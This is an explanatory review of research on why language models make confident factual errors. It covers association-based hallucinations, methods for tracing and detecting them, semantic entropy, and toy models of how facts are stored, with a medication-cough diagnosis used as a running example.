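Popularity can refer to an answer or to the link between an answer and the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines the popularity of answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. Changing the popularity of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, while keeping the questions the same, caused large swings in accuracy. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, whose Wikipedia page has fewer views.

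Hu and colleagues tested the effect of strong links with questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. In their example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may still choose Albert Einstein over Enrico Fermi, because training text links Einstein strongly with relativity. In one version of the test, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge does not explain all of them. The cough test is closer to this test than to the test of famous options, because enalapril's link with coughing makes it tempting.

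The same study includes a theorem that a frequent shortcut can beat the correct answer. However, the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, so it largely assumes the neglect that needs explaining.

Competition between answers probably explains errors about common facts better than errors about obscure ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B. For common facts, the correct answer was among the five most probable candidates about half the time. For obscure facts, it usually ranked much lower and was outside the top 100 in over a third of cases. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that errors that depend on the model's representation of the subject occur mainly with popular subjects.

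### Tracing an answer to parts of the prompt

Explaining an error by overshadowing means comparing whole patterns in the training text. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, instead look for the words in a prompt that lead to a wrong answer. They define a subsequence as a selection of tokens in their original order, even if other words come between them, such as "cough … enalapril" in Farag's prompt.

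The association score Ψ measures how much more often an answer appears when the prompt contains a particular subsequence:

Ψ = log [ p(answer appears | prompt contains the subsequence) / p(answer appears) ]

Suppose "enalapril" and "reflux" each appear in 2% of a model's answers across all prompts. If "enalapril" appears in 60% of answers when the prompt contains "cough … enalapril", its score is log(0.60 / 0.02), or 3.4 with natural logarithms. If "reflux" appears in 10% of answers when the prompt contains "weight gain … cough", its score is log(0.10 / 0.02), or 1.6. A score of zero would mean that the words in the prompt don't change how often the answer appears.

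In the simplified theory, the model adds up the scores of all the subsequences in the prompt. If two answers are equally common overall, an error occurs when the wrong answer's total exceeds the right answer's. If the wrong answer's total is much higher, the model should repeat the error consistently. If the totals are close, the answer depends on chance, which would produce the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations.

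The simple sum also assumes that subsequences act independently, which is doubtful when they share words. Order is a particular difficulty in the cough test because a subsequence preserves the order of the words, but the correct answer depends on the order of events. The two can differ, as in "she started enalapril after she began to cough".

Computing Ψ exactly would require every possible prompt, so Sun and colleagues approximate it with a tracing algorithm:

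1. Make 512 variations of the prompt by replacing randomly chosen tokens with similar ones.
2. Run the model on the variations and record when the wrong answer appears.
3. Calculate Ψ for each token of the original prompt and keep the 20 with the highest scores.
4. Extend each of these with one more token from the prompt, calculate the new scores and again keep the best 20.
5. Repeat until the subsequence reaches the chosen length or the score stops improving.

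To test the results, the researchers kept the selected tokens, replaced the rest of the prompt with other text and counted how often the same wrong answer returned. The errors involved subjects such as biographies, scientific references and computer code. With half the original tokens kept, the wrong answer returned 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. The best competing methods reached 19.8% for Llama and 27.5% for Olmo. The paper describes its result as more than twice the second-best, which is true for Llama but not for Olmo.

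Some of these errors recur easily by chance. On one set of numerical questions, every method reproduced the wrong answer at least half the time. In a more striking case, GPT-4o received a web link to a scientific paper but summarised a different paper, about an optimisation method called Adam. Pieces of the link could still produce "Adam" when surrounded by random text.

The researchers also searched Dolma, Olmo's training text. For each traced subsequence, they calculated how often documents that contained it also contained the wrong answer. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how often the subsequence brought back the error. This supports the idea that the associations come from training text, though it can't prove that those documents caused the errors.

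No known study has traced the cough error in this way. The method needs only a model's answers, so researchers could also try it on closed models. If a model gave the same diagnosis in many unrelated cases containing "cough" and "enalapril", the familiar link would be a much stronger explanation than it is now.

### When words go together without a fact

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) asked in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* whether a model that has learned to produce the right word has also learned the fact. They invented countries and cities and paired each city with a real animal, so that no model could already know the answers. In one example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion.

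They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 and Gemma on two versions of the facts. One stated them directly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The indirect version gave several cities different colours, with Copperton in green, and then stated that the capital of Andoria was green. Because the passage mentioned several cities, a model could not learn the answer just from which city appeared near Andoria.

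Two ratios helped to separate the fact from mere co-occurrence:

comparison ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | the same words)

negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that knows the fact should have a high comparison ratio and a high negation ratio. After training on direct statements, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, meaning they were about as likely to continue with "Copperton" after "is not" as after "is".

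The table gives accuracy for LLaMA 3 8B. An example of a question that combines two facts is "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?"

| Training | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect passages | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Direct statements, with upper layers reset and retrained | 100% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

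To find where the model stored what it had learned, the researchers undid the fine-tuning in successive layers and checked which abilities disappeared. After training on direct statements, the model relied mostly on the middle layers for simple questions and on the lowest third for multiple-choice questions. After training on indirect passages, it relied on the lowest third for both. Zhang, Li and Wu conclude that the middle layers store co-occurrence and the lower layers store facts. They therefore tried resetting the upper two thirds and training again, which produced the improvement shown in the table's bottom row.

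The division is not absolute, however. When they trained only the lowest layers on direct statements, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was just 51.2%, so those layers can apparently learn co-occurrence too. The experiment covered only fine-tuning on a few invented facts, so its results may not apply to what a model learns in its original training. Choe and colleagues later found that the layers that matter most for recall vary between model families, which is another reason for caution. Hu and colleagues' tests suggest that newer models still sometimes favour an association over what the prompt states, but the tests measured only answers and could not locate the cause.

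A researcher could test for the cough error with a measure like the negation ratio, by comparing how likely a model is to blame enalapril when the cough starts after the first dose and when it starts before. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the order makes little or no difference to the answer. It would not show why, because a model could fail to work out the order or, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, work it out and then disregard it.

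### Anchoring in a clinician

Farag's explanations include anchoring, which means relying too heavily on an early impression and adjusting too little to later evidence. A busy doctor could make the same error as the models, and the familiar link between ACE inhibitors and cough would be misleading even in many cases where the drug came first. Shaughnessy, in *Two-thirds of coughs developing in patients using an ACE-inhibitor*, summarises a meta-analysis of placebo-controlled trials that attributed about two thirds of the coughs that develop during treatment to causes other than the drug.

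But anchoring doesn't fit the order of the prompt well, because the asthma and weight gain come at the beginning and enalapril comes near the end. If the models anchored on anything, it was an association from training rather than the first evidence they received. Farag could test this by moving the prescription to the start of the prompt while keeping the dates the same.

The same wrong diagnosis could also have different causes in different doctors. One might misread the dates (a slip), while another might know the dates but misapply a rule about ACE inhibitors (a mistake). An interview could help distinguish the two. With a model, we can't tell from the wrong diagnosis alone whether it failed to work out the order of events or gave that order too little weight, and neither possibility requires the mental processes behind a doctor's anchoring. Writing out a timeline might be enough for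 a doctor who had overlooked the dates, but it did not correct every model Farag tested.

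## Errors that depend on what the model knows about the subject

When a model attributes a cough to enalapril, the answer might come from what the model has learned about enalapril, or the model might attribute the cough to any drug the case mentions. For simpler questions, researchers with access to a model's internals can test this by blocking information about the subject from reaching the point where the model produces its answer, then measuring how much the answer changes.

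Cheang, Chan and colleagues did this with thousands of questions about people in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a study from October 2025 that they later revised. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Their matching example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so people can also mistake a strong association for a fact.

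### How the sorting works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a prompt, and record its answer and the probability of every possible next token.
2. Check the answer against Wikidata, a public database.
3. Run the prompt again, but block attention from the subject's tokens.
4. Measure how far the probabilities have shifted.
5. Call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its shift exceeds the average shift for correct answers. Otherwise, call it an unassociated hallucination.

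The size of the shift is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the set of probabilities before blocking, *Q* the set after it and *M* the average of the two:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if *P* and *Q* have no tokens in common. The probabilities in the table are invented. Brenda Johnston is the study's example of a person the model knows nothing about.

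| Prompt | Before blocking | After blocking | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack Obama was born in the city of" | Chicago 0.70, Honolulu 0.20, other 0.10 | Chicago 0.10, Honolulu 0.10, other 0.80 | 0.42 |
| "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" | Portland 0.15, Chicago 0.10, other 0.75 | Portland 0.10, Chicago 0.10, other 0.80 | 0.004 |

If the average for correct answers were 0.30, "Chicago" would be an associated hallucination for Obama, and "Portland" would be an unassociated one for Johnston.

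The study's questions were about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, not cities. The answers to these questions are easier to check.

### Famous subjects

The table gives the results for two open models, LLaMA-3-8B from 2024 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
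| Associated share of all errors | 16% | 14% |

Most errors were unassociated, but the proportions depended heavily on how well known the person was. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1% were associated. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated, so about 29% of the errors in that group were associated.

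Associative errors also rose from 1% to 14% of all answers, while errors overall became rarer. A model can misuse information about a person only after learning it. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, the share in everyday use is probably closer to 29% than to 16%.

### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether five signals could distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. For the signals from inside the model, they trained a simple classifier on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. They tested each signal on 200 correct and 200 wrong answers. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A score of 0.69 means that, given one wrong and one correct answer chosen at random, the detector rates the wrong one as more likely to be wrong 69% of the time.

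| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 for associated hallucinations and from 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones.

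Even the best of these detectors would be hard to use for associated hallucinations. At a middle setting, it caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. If those rates held for all of LLaMA's answers, the detector would flag about 850 associated hallucinations and 1,130 correct answers.

Refusal training also worked less well on associated hallucinations. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that it had answered wrongly while keeping its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. The model declined 82% of new questions when it was trained and tested on unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% when it was trained and tested on associated ones.

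After learning to decline questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, the model also declined 28% of questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. It was therefore no better than chance at telling an associated hallucination from a correct answer.

A shared internal process would explain both results. In the recall process that Geva and colleagues described, attention carries information about the subject to the last token. Cheang and colleagues found that this flow was about as strong for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the hidden states at the last token varied widely between questions in both groups, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction). For unassociated hallucinations, the average was about 0.5.

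In unassociated hallucinations, little information about the subject reaches the last token. A classifier can learn to recognise this pattern, or refusal training can teach the model to refuse when it occurs. Associated hallucinations lack this pattern. For example, "Chicago" reaches the last token in much the same way whether the question is where Obama taught, for which it is the right answer, or where he was born, for which it is wrong.

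The detectors may have been responding partly to how obscure a subject was. Page views alone, which contain no information about the model, scored 0.87 for unassociated hallucinations in LLaMA, compared with 0.93 for the best internal signal. A detector that responds mainly to unfamiliar subjects would be of little help with a common drug like ciprofloxacin.

### Problems with the sorting rule

The threshold is an average, so many correct answers also fall below it. If five correct answers shift by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, their average is 0.3, and three of the five are below it. A wrong answer with a shift of 0.2 would then count as unassociated, although it depends on the subject as much as a typical correct answer does. A lower threshold would raise the associated share above 16%, so that figure depends partly on the choice of threshold.

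The sorting also makes a gap in detection likely. Correct answers tend to depend on the subject, and the unassociated group contains the wrong answers that depend on it least. Any signal related to that dependence will therefore separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers more easily than it separates associated ones. The low scores for associated hallucinations are more informative than the gap. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish these hallucinations from correct answers, and even the best classifier performed poorly. If the hidden states contained a clear sign of falsehood, the classifiers should have learned to detect it.

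A large shift also does not prove that the model has learned anything about the subject. A person's name can suggest a sex, a language or a country, and the model could use these clues to guess a father's first name. Blocking the name would change the guess, so the rule could count the guess as associated. The same could happen with Mo and colleagues' invented drug "dimicillin", whose ending suggests a class of drugs.

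An error's dependence on the subject also does not show that the wrong answer often appears near the subject in text. Cheang and colleagues did not search the models' training data. Sun and colleagues searched Olmo's training data for prompt words that reproduced an error, but they did not sort errors by whether they depended on what the model knows about the subject. A researcher could combine the two methods by sorting Olmo's errors this way and then counting how often each wrong answer appears with its subject in the training data. Repeating the count with the same answers paired with other subjects would show how many matches to expect by chance.

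Both models are small and now old, and no known study has applied the rule to drugs. There is some evidence that larger models can also give a wrong answer when the right one is available to them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the versions trained to follow instructions, between 16% and 47% of hallucinations occurred when the correct answer already had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. The study did not measure how much the hallucinations depended on the subject, so it can't show whether associated hallucinations also become more common in larger models.

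### Missing knowledge and failed selection

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted errors by whether the model had retrieved the correct answer. They translated the output of each MLP block at the subject's last token into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. If the correct answer reached the top 1% in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it. Otherwise, they concluded that the model knew too little about the subject.

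| Model | Errors | Missing knowledge | Failed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The top 1% is a lenient threshold. Llama-2 has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the correct answer only needs to rank in the top 320 in at least one layer. If the rankings were random and independent across layers, the probability of this would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. Real layers are far from independent, but some of the apparent failures of selection could still be due to chance.

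Causal interventions gave better evidence for the two causes. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's tokens until the correct answer happened to become more probable than the wrong one. They then copied internal outputs between the original and noisy runs to find which ones affected the answer. Early MLP blocks had the most effect on errors from missing knowledge, and late attention on errors from failed selection.

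When selection failed, the wrong answers also had a stronger link to the subject than the correct ones did. On a measure of similarity between the model's initial representations, wrong answers averaged 1.69 and correct ones 1.17. When knowledge was missing, the averages were 0.81 and 0.47. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when knowledge was missing, but the entropy they report was slightly lower in those cases (4.54, against 4.76 for failed selection), which suggests slightly more certainty.

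An associated hallucination could occur because the model never learned the correct answer, or because it retrieved the correct answer and then selected another. The output could shift in the same way in either case.

### Subjects that do not exist

When a question is about an invented subject, a model has no facts to retrieve, so the only correct response is to decline to answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models 200 questions for each of 15 relations, using invented people, companies, stars and other things as subjects. A model answered "United States" when asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in.

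Lu and colleagues suspected that some relations make it easier to produce an answer without any knowledge. A relation is linear if a single formula approximately turns the model's representation of any subject into that of the matching object:

object ≈ *W* × subject + *b*

The matrix *W* and the list of numbers *b* are the same for every subject, so the formula gives an output even for a subject that was not in the model's training data, just as a formula for converting miles to kilometres works for any number. The model has no such formula for a relation that is not linear, and may be more likely to decline to answer.

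The researchers measured linearity by fitting the formula to three quarters of the real facts for each relation and testing it on the rest. The score is the average gain in cosine similarity to the object when the formula's output replaces the subject's own representation. A landmark's country scored 0.94 and a star's constellation 0.92, while a company's chief executive scored 0.62.

Models tended to invent an answer instead of declining more often when the relation in the question was more linear. The correlation between linearity and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and was 0.58 for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion.

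These are correlations across only 15 relations, and Lu and colleagues did not intervene in the models to test the cause. There are also far fewer countries than possible names for a chief executive, so "United States" is an easier guess however the model computes the answer. The researchers' controls suggest that linearity matters beyond such differences in ease of guessing, but they could not fully separate the two.

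Linearity also had a benefit for real subjects. When the models answered, they were more often right about linear relations, and their wrong answers were more often of the right type, such as "Nike" as the maker of a camera part. For non-linear relations, they more often invented people. Nobody seems to have measured whether "treats" or "should be avoided in" is linear. If both are, a model could easily produce a plausible disease for an unfamiliar drug under either relation.

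### Uncertainty signals that go unused

Models may answer questions about a subject even when their hidden states reveal that they know little about it. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, March 2026) claims that models reliably detect uncertain inputs but that this signal has little effect on the output. When Ruscio and Thompson connected the signal directly to the output, they reported that models once again declined to answer.

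*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a revision of the paper completed by October, makes the narrower claim that the correct answer is sometimes readable in the middle layers although the model selects another. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a trained decoder ranked the correct first token above similar alternatives in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control decoder trained on random labels.

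Ruscio and Thompson also disclosed that they had processed the final hidden state incorrectly in an earlier version, and they withdrew its conclusion that models fall into two types. They do not say that this error undermined the March claim about uncertainty, but the claim no longer appears in the revision. Cheang and colleagues' results give further reason to doubt it, because associated hallucinations should have been easier to detect if models reliably detected their own uncertainty.

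A weaker version of the claim is plausible for errors caused by missing knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If the test instead deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and declining would be better.

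A simple instruction can apparently bring out some of this unused uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in many wordings. When the prompt didn't invite uncertainty, the models made confident errors in every wording for 36% of the questions they got wrong. The share fell to 4% when the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain. However, a single expression of uncertainty in any wording removed a question from this group, so the models may still have answered most wordings confidently.

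### Semantic entropy and stable errors

Another way to look for uncertainty is to ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues' detector for arbitrary errors does this. A plain comparison of wording would exaggerate the differences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. The detector therefore samples ten answers and uses a language model to group those that imply each other. It then calculates the semantic entropy from the probability *p* of each group:

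semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The table uses invented answers and a simpler version of the method, in which *p* is each group's share of the ten answers.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target of sotorasib? | 6 KRAS G12C, 4 KRAS G12D | 0.67 |
| What does an obscure protein do? | 10 different functions | 2.30 |
| Who should avoid ciprofloxacin? | 10 myasthenia gravis | 0 |
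| Who should avoid ciprofloxacin? | 10 urinary tract infection | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score, though one answer is right and the other is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with such stable errors.

Semantic entropy was tested on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, with LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and had an average AUROC of 0.79. A version that ignored meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. Grouping by meaning can create false alarms. LLaMA 2 correctly dated the launch of a television service, sometimes to 1 October 1998 and sometimes to 1998, and the method counted these as different answers.

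A good average can hide poor detection of one kind of error. In a simpler test of consistency, Cheang and colleagues compared five answers to each question from LLaMA. The AUROC was 0.837 for unassociated hallucinations but only 0.618 for associated ones. If 16% of errors are associated, the overall score would be:

0.16 × 0.618 + 0.84 × 0.837 = 0.80

That score looks respectable and is close to Farquhar and colleagues' average, even though the test does little better than chance on associated hallucinations. The score for associated hallucinations is still above 0.5, so some of them vary from one attempt to the next, though others are stable.

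A stable error does not show that the model lacks the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) identifies errors that models make with certainty even though they have the correct knowledge. It reports that some methods for reducing hallucinations work well on average but fail disproportionately on these errors.

Rewording a question exposes some errors that repeating it would not. In Kim and colleagues' study, the models answered at least one version correctly for 62% of the questions they first got wrong. A user would not know which answer to trust, but disagreement between the answers could serve as a warning.

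The errors that survived every rewording were harder to detect. Kim and colleagues call them "confabulations", which is almost the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of these persistent errors, compared with 36% of those that some rewording corrected. Results varied widely between detectors, and those that used hidden states did better on persistent errors than those that compared answers. Even methods that gave the model outside information corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, perhaps because that information did not always include the missing fact.

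## The right subject with the wrong relation

Some stable errors may result from how a model stores facts. An older theory treats the MLP blocks as a lookup table, with an entry for every pair of subject and relation. In the theory that Ravfogel and colleagues published in May 2026, the subject's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) holds the facts, and the MLP block only selects one of them. This theory predicts that a model short of space will often give a fact that is true of the right subject but belongs to the wrong relation.

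### A toy model of ciprofloxacin

Suppose a model knows three facts about ciprofloxacin and represents each possible answer by a number: 1 for urinary tract infection, 2 for myasthenia gravis and 3 for tendon rupture. With three dimensions, each relation can have its own position in the drug's vector. The first position is for "treats", the second for "should be avoided in" and the third for "can cause". The vector is the sum of the three facts:

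(1, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (1, 2, 3)

The relation in the question also has a number, the position of its answer. For each position in the vector, the selector subtracts 4 for every step between that position and the one given by the question. It then replaces negative results with zero and adds up the results.

| Question | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
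| What does it treat? (1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 4, so 0 | 3 − 8, so 0 | 1 | Urinary tract infection |
| Who should avoid it? (2) | 1 − 4, so 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 4, so 0 | 2 | Myasthenia gravis |
| What can it cause? (3) | 1 − 8, so 0 | 2 − 4, so 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 | Tendon rupture |

The selector contains no facts about ciprofloxacin, so it works equally well for other drugs. For pyridostigmine, which treats myasthenia gravis, the 2 would be in the first position instead of the second.

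Now suppose the vector has only two dimensions, so two relations have to share a position. If these are "treats" and "should be avoided in", the position might hold the average of 1 and 2, making the vector (1.5, 3). The model can still retrieve the fact that ciprofloxacin can cause tendon rupture, but it retrieves 1.5 both for what the drug treats and for who should avoid it. It therefore gives the same answer to both questions, and at least one answer is wrong. If it rounds down to 1, it lists urinary tract infection as a reason to avoid the drug, and if it rounds up to 2, it lists myasthenia gravis as a condition the drug treats.

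Representing answers as single numbers is misleading in one respect, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2, which stands for a third answer. The proof by Ravfogel and colleagues avoids this by giving each answer a code of +1s and −1s. With 4,096 possible answers, each code has 6 × log₂ 4,096 = 72 entries. The score for two codes is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Identical codes score 72, and unrelated random codes score about 0. The average of two codes scores about 36 with each of them, but usually between −12 and 12 with any other code. A mixture of two facts therefore resembles both and very little else, which is why the theory predicts wrong-relation errors rather than arbitrary ones.

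Ravfogel and colleagues call these errors "gating failures". They also predict "crowding", which produces near-neighbour errors because the vectors for two subjects or two answers are too close together. In the toy model, if myasthenia gravis were 2 and a similar disease were 2.1, a small disturbance could turn one into the other.

### Training a model with too little space

The proof shows that a model can store every fact if its vectors have 6*R* log₂ *N* + 1 dimensions, where *R* is the number of relations and *N* the number of subjects. For 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, that is 1,153 dimensions. Trained models made no errors with 128.

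To study errors, the researchers trained smaller models, each a single-layer transformer that had to learn 65,536 facts. For every relation, they randomly matched the 4,096 subjects with 4,096 possible answers, using each answer once. They then sorted every wrong answer. A wrong-relation error was the subject's correct answer for one of the other 15 relations. A near-neighbour error was either the correct answer for one of the ten most similar subjects or one of the ten answers most similar to the correct one. Similarity means closeness between the model's vectors.

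In the table, the error columns give shares of all wrong answers. The last column gives the median rank of the correct answer when the model was wrong.

| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Wrong relation | Similar subject | Similar answer | Rank of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
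| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Chance | | | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

Of the 4,096 possible answers, 4,095 are wrong, and 15 of those are correct for the same subject under a different relation. A model that picked a wrong answer at random would therefore make a wrong-relation error 15 / 4,095 = 0.37% of the time.

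In the models with 24, 32 or 48 dimensions, wrong-relation errors made up 78% to 84% of all errors, more than 200 times the chance rate. Wrong-relation and near-neighbour errors together made up 84% to 89%. The prediction was less successful with 16 or 64 dimensions. About half of the 16-dimension model's errors fitted neither family, as did about a quarter of the 64-dimension model's, although the latter made few errors of any kind.

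The model with 48 dimensions gave 36% of its probability to the correct answer and 34% to the subject's 15 other answers. When it was wrong, the correct answer had a median rank of third out of 4,096. Many of these errors therefore look like failures to separate stored facts rather than failures to learn them.

### Storing the facts elsewhere

The frozen rows of the table come from a control experiment. The researchers fixed each subject's vector at its random starting value, so training could store the facts only in the rest of the network. At about 57% accuracy, wrong-relation errors fell from 84% to 39% of all errors. At about 7% accuracy, they fell from 78% to 10%.

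Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the way a model stores facts can be inferred from its pattern of errors. The difference is large, but 39% is still about 100 times the chance rate, so a wrong-relation error in a single answer is weak evidence for either kind of storage. The models also differed in size as well as storage. To reach similar accuracy, the frozen models needed vectors about five times as long, and their MLP blocks were larger.

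Another experiment provides better evidence that the MLP block acts as a selector. After training a model, the researchers froze the MLP block and invented new random facts. They calculated which subject vectors would encode these facts and put those vectors into the model. Without further training, the model correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done. When the researchers repeated the experiment on models trained with frozen vectors, accuracy was near chance.

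### How far the prediction applies to drugs

Real drug facts differ from the random, artificial ones in ways that could change the errors. Each artificial subject had exactly one answer per relation, while ciprofloxacin treats many infections that many other drugs also treat. The artificial facts were also equally common, but Rayeed and colleagues found that ordinary text mentions indications more often than contraindications. A mixture of the two might therefore lean towards the indication, though the theory does not cover this case.

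Random facts probably also make near-neighbour errors too rare. Similar drugs such as fluoxetine and paroxetine share many facts, which can lead a model to store them close together. In the experiment, subjects with similar vectors were not actually similar.

The shared pool of answers matters most for medicine, because indications and contraindications also draw their answers from the same pool, while the answers to "belongs to the class" are drug classes. Ravfogel and colleagues also analysed a simpler case in which no two relations share any answers. The proof then needs only 6 × log₂ (4,096 × 16) = 96 dimensions instead of 1,153. Each answer's code is the subject's code joined to the relation's code, so the model has nothing to select. This suggests that a model is more likely to swap an indication with a contraindication than with a drug class. That is an inference, because the researchers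 did not count errors in the simpler case.

The errors also depend on a shortage of space, and nobody seems to have measured whether large models lack space for drug facts. Those models have dozens of layers, while the model in the experiment had one.

Ravfogel and colleagues examined existing models, but only to test whether a subject's hidden state contains its facts in an easily readable form. For each relation, they fitted a linear formula to facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. In Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, the formulas predicted the first token of the answer correctly 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The formulas worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, so these models seem to build up the list of facts gradually rather than storing it complete at the start.

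This supports the theory's account of storage but does not show that a selector reads the facts in the same way. The researchers left sorting these models' errors to future work. Other researchers have intervened in existing models, and their results provide evidence about separate parts of the mechanism.

### Replacing the relation

If selection is a separate step, researchers should be able to change the relation partway through the computation while keeping the subject. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, did this in four open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters.

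The method copies the hidden state of one prompt's last token into another prompt at the same layer. For example, the state might come from a prompt about the language of Japan and go into one that asks for the capital of France. The answer "Paris" would mean that the copied state had no effect, "Japanese" that it carried a complete answer, and "French" that it carried only the relation, which the model then applied to France.

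At the most effective middle layer of each model, the answer matched the "French" pattern in 79% to 86% of cases and the "Japanese" pattern in at most 11%. Answering "French" to a question about a capital is a wrong-relation error, so Agarwal could produce such errors deliberately. In later layers, the copied state increasingly contained the complete answer.

Agarwal also measured the layer at which each part of the question began to determine the answer, defined as the first layer where copying succeeded more than 40% of the time.

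| Model | Layers in model | Relation takes control | Subject takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The gap was 10 to 16 layers. With a stricter threshold of 50%, it shrank to 4 to 10 layers, but the order stayed the same. Information about the subject was present much earlier, at the subject's own token. Copying the state of "Japan" over that of "France" in the early layers changed the answer to "Tokyo" in 90% to 100% of such cases. Copying the last token's state at those layers succeeded only about 2.4% of the time.

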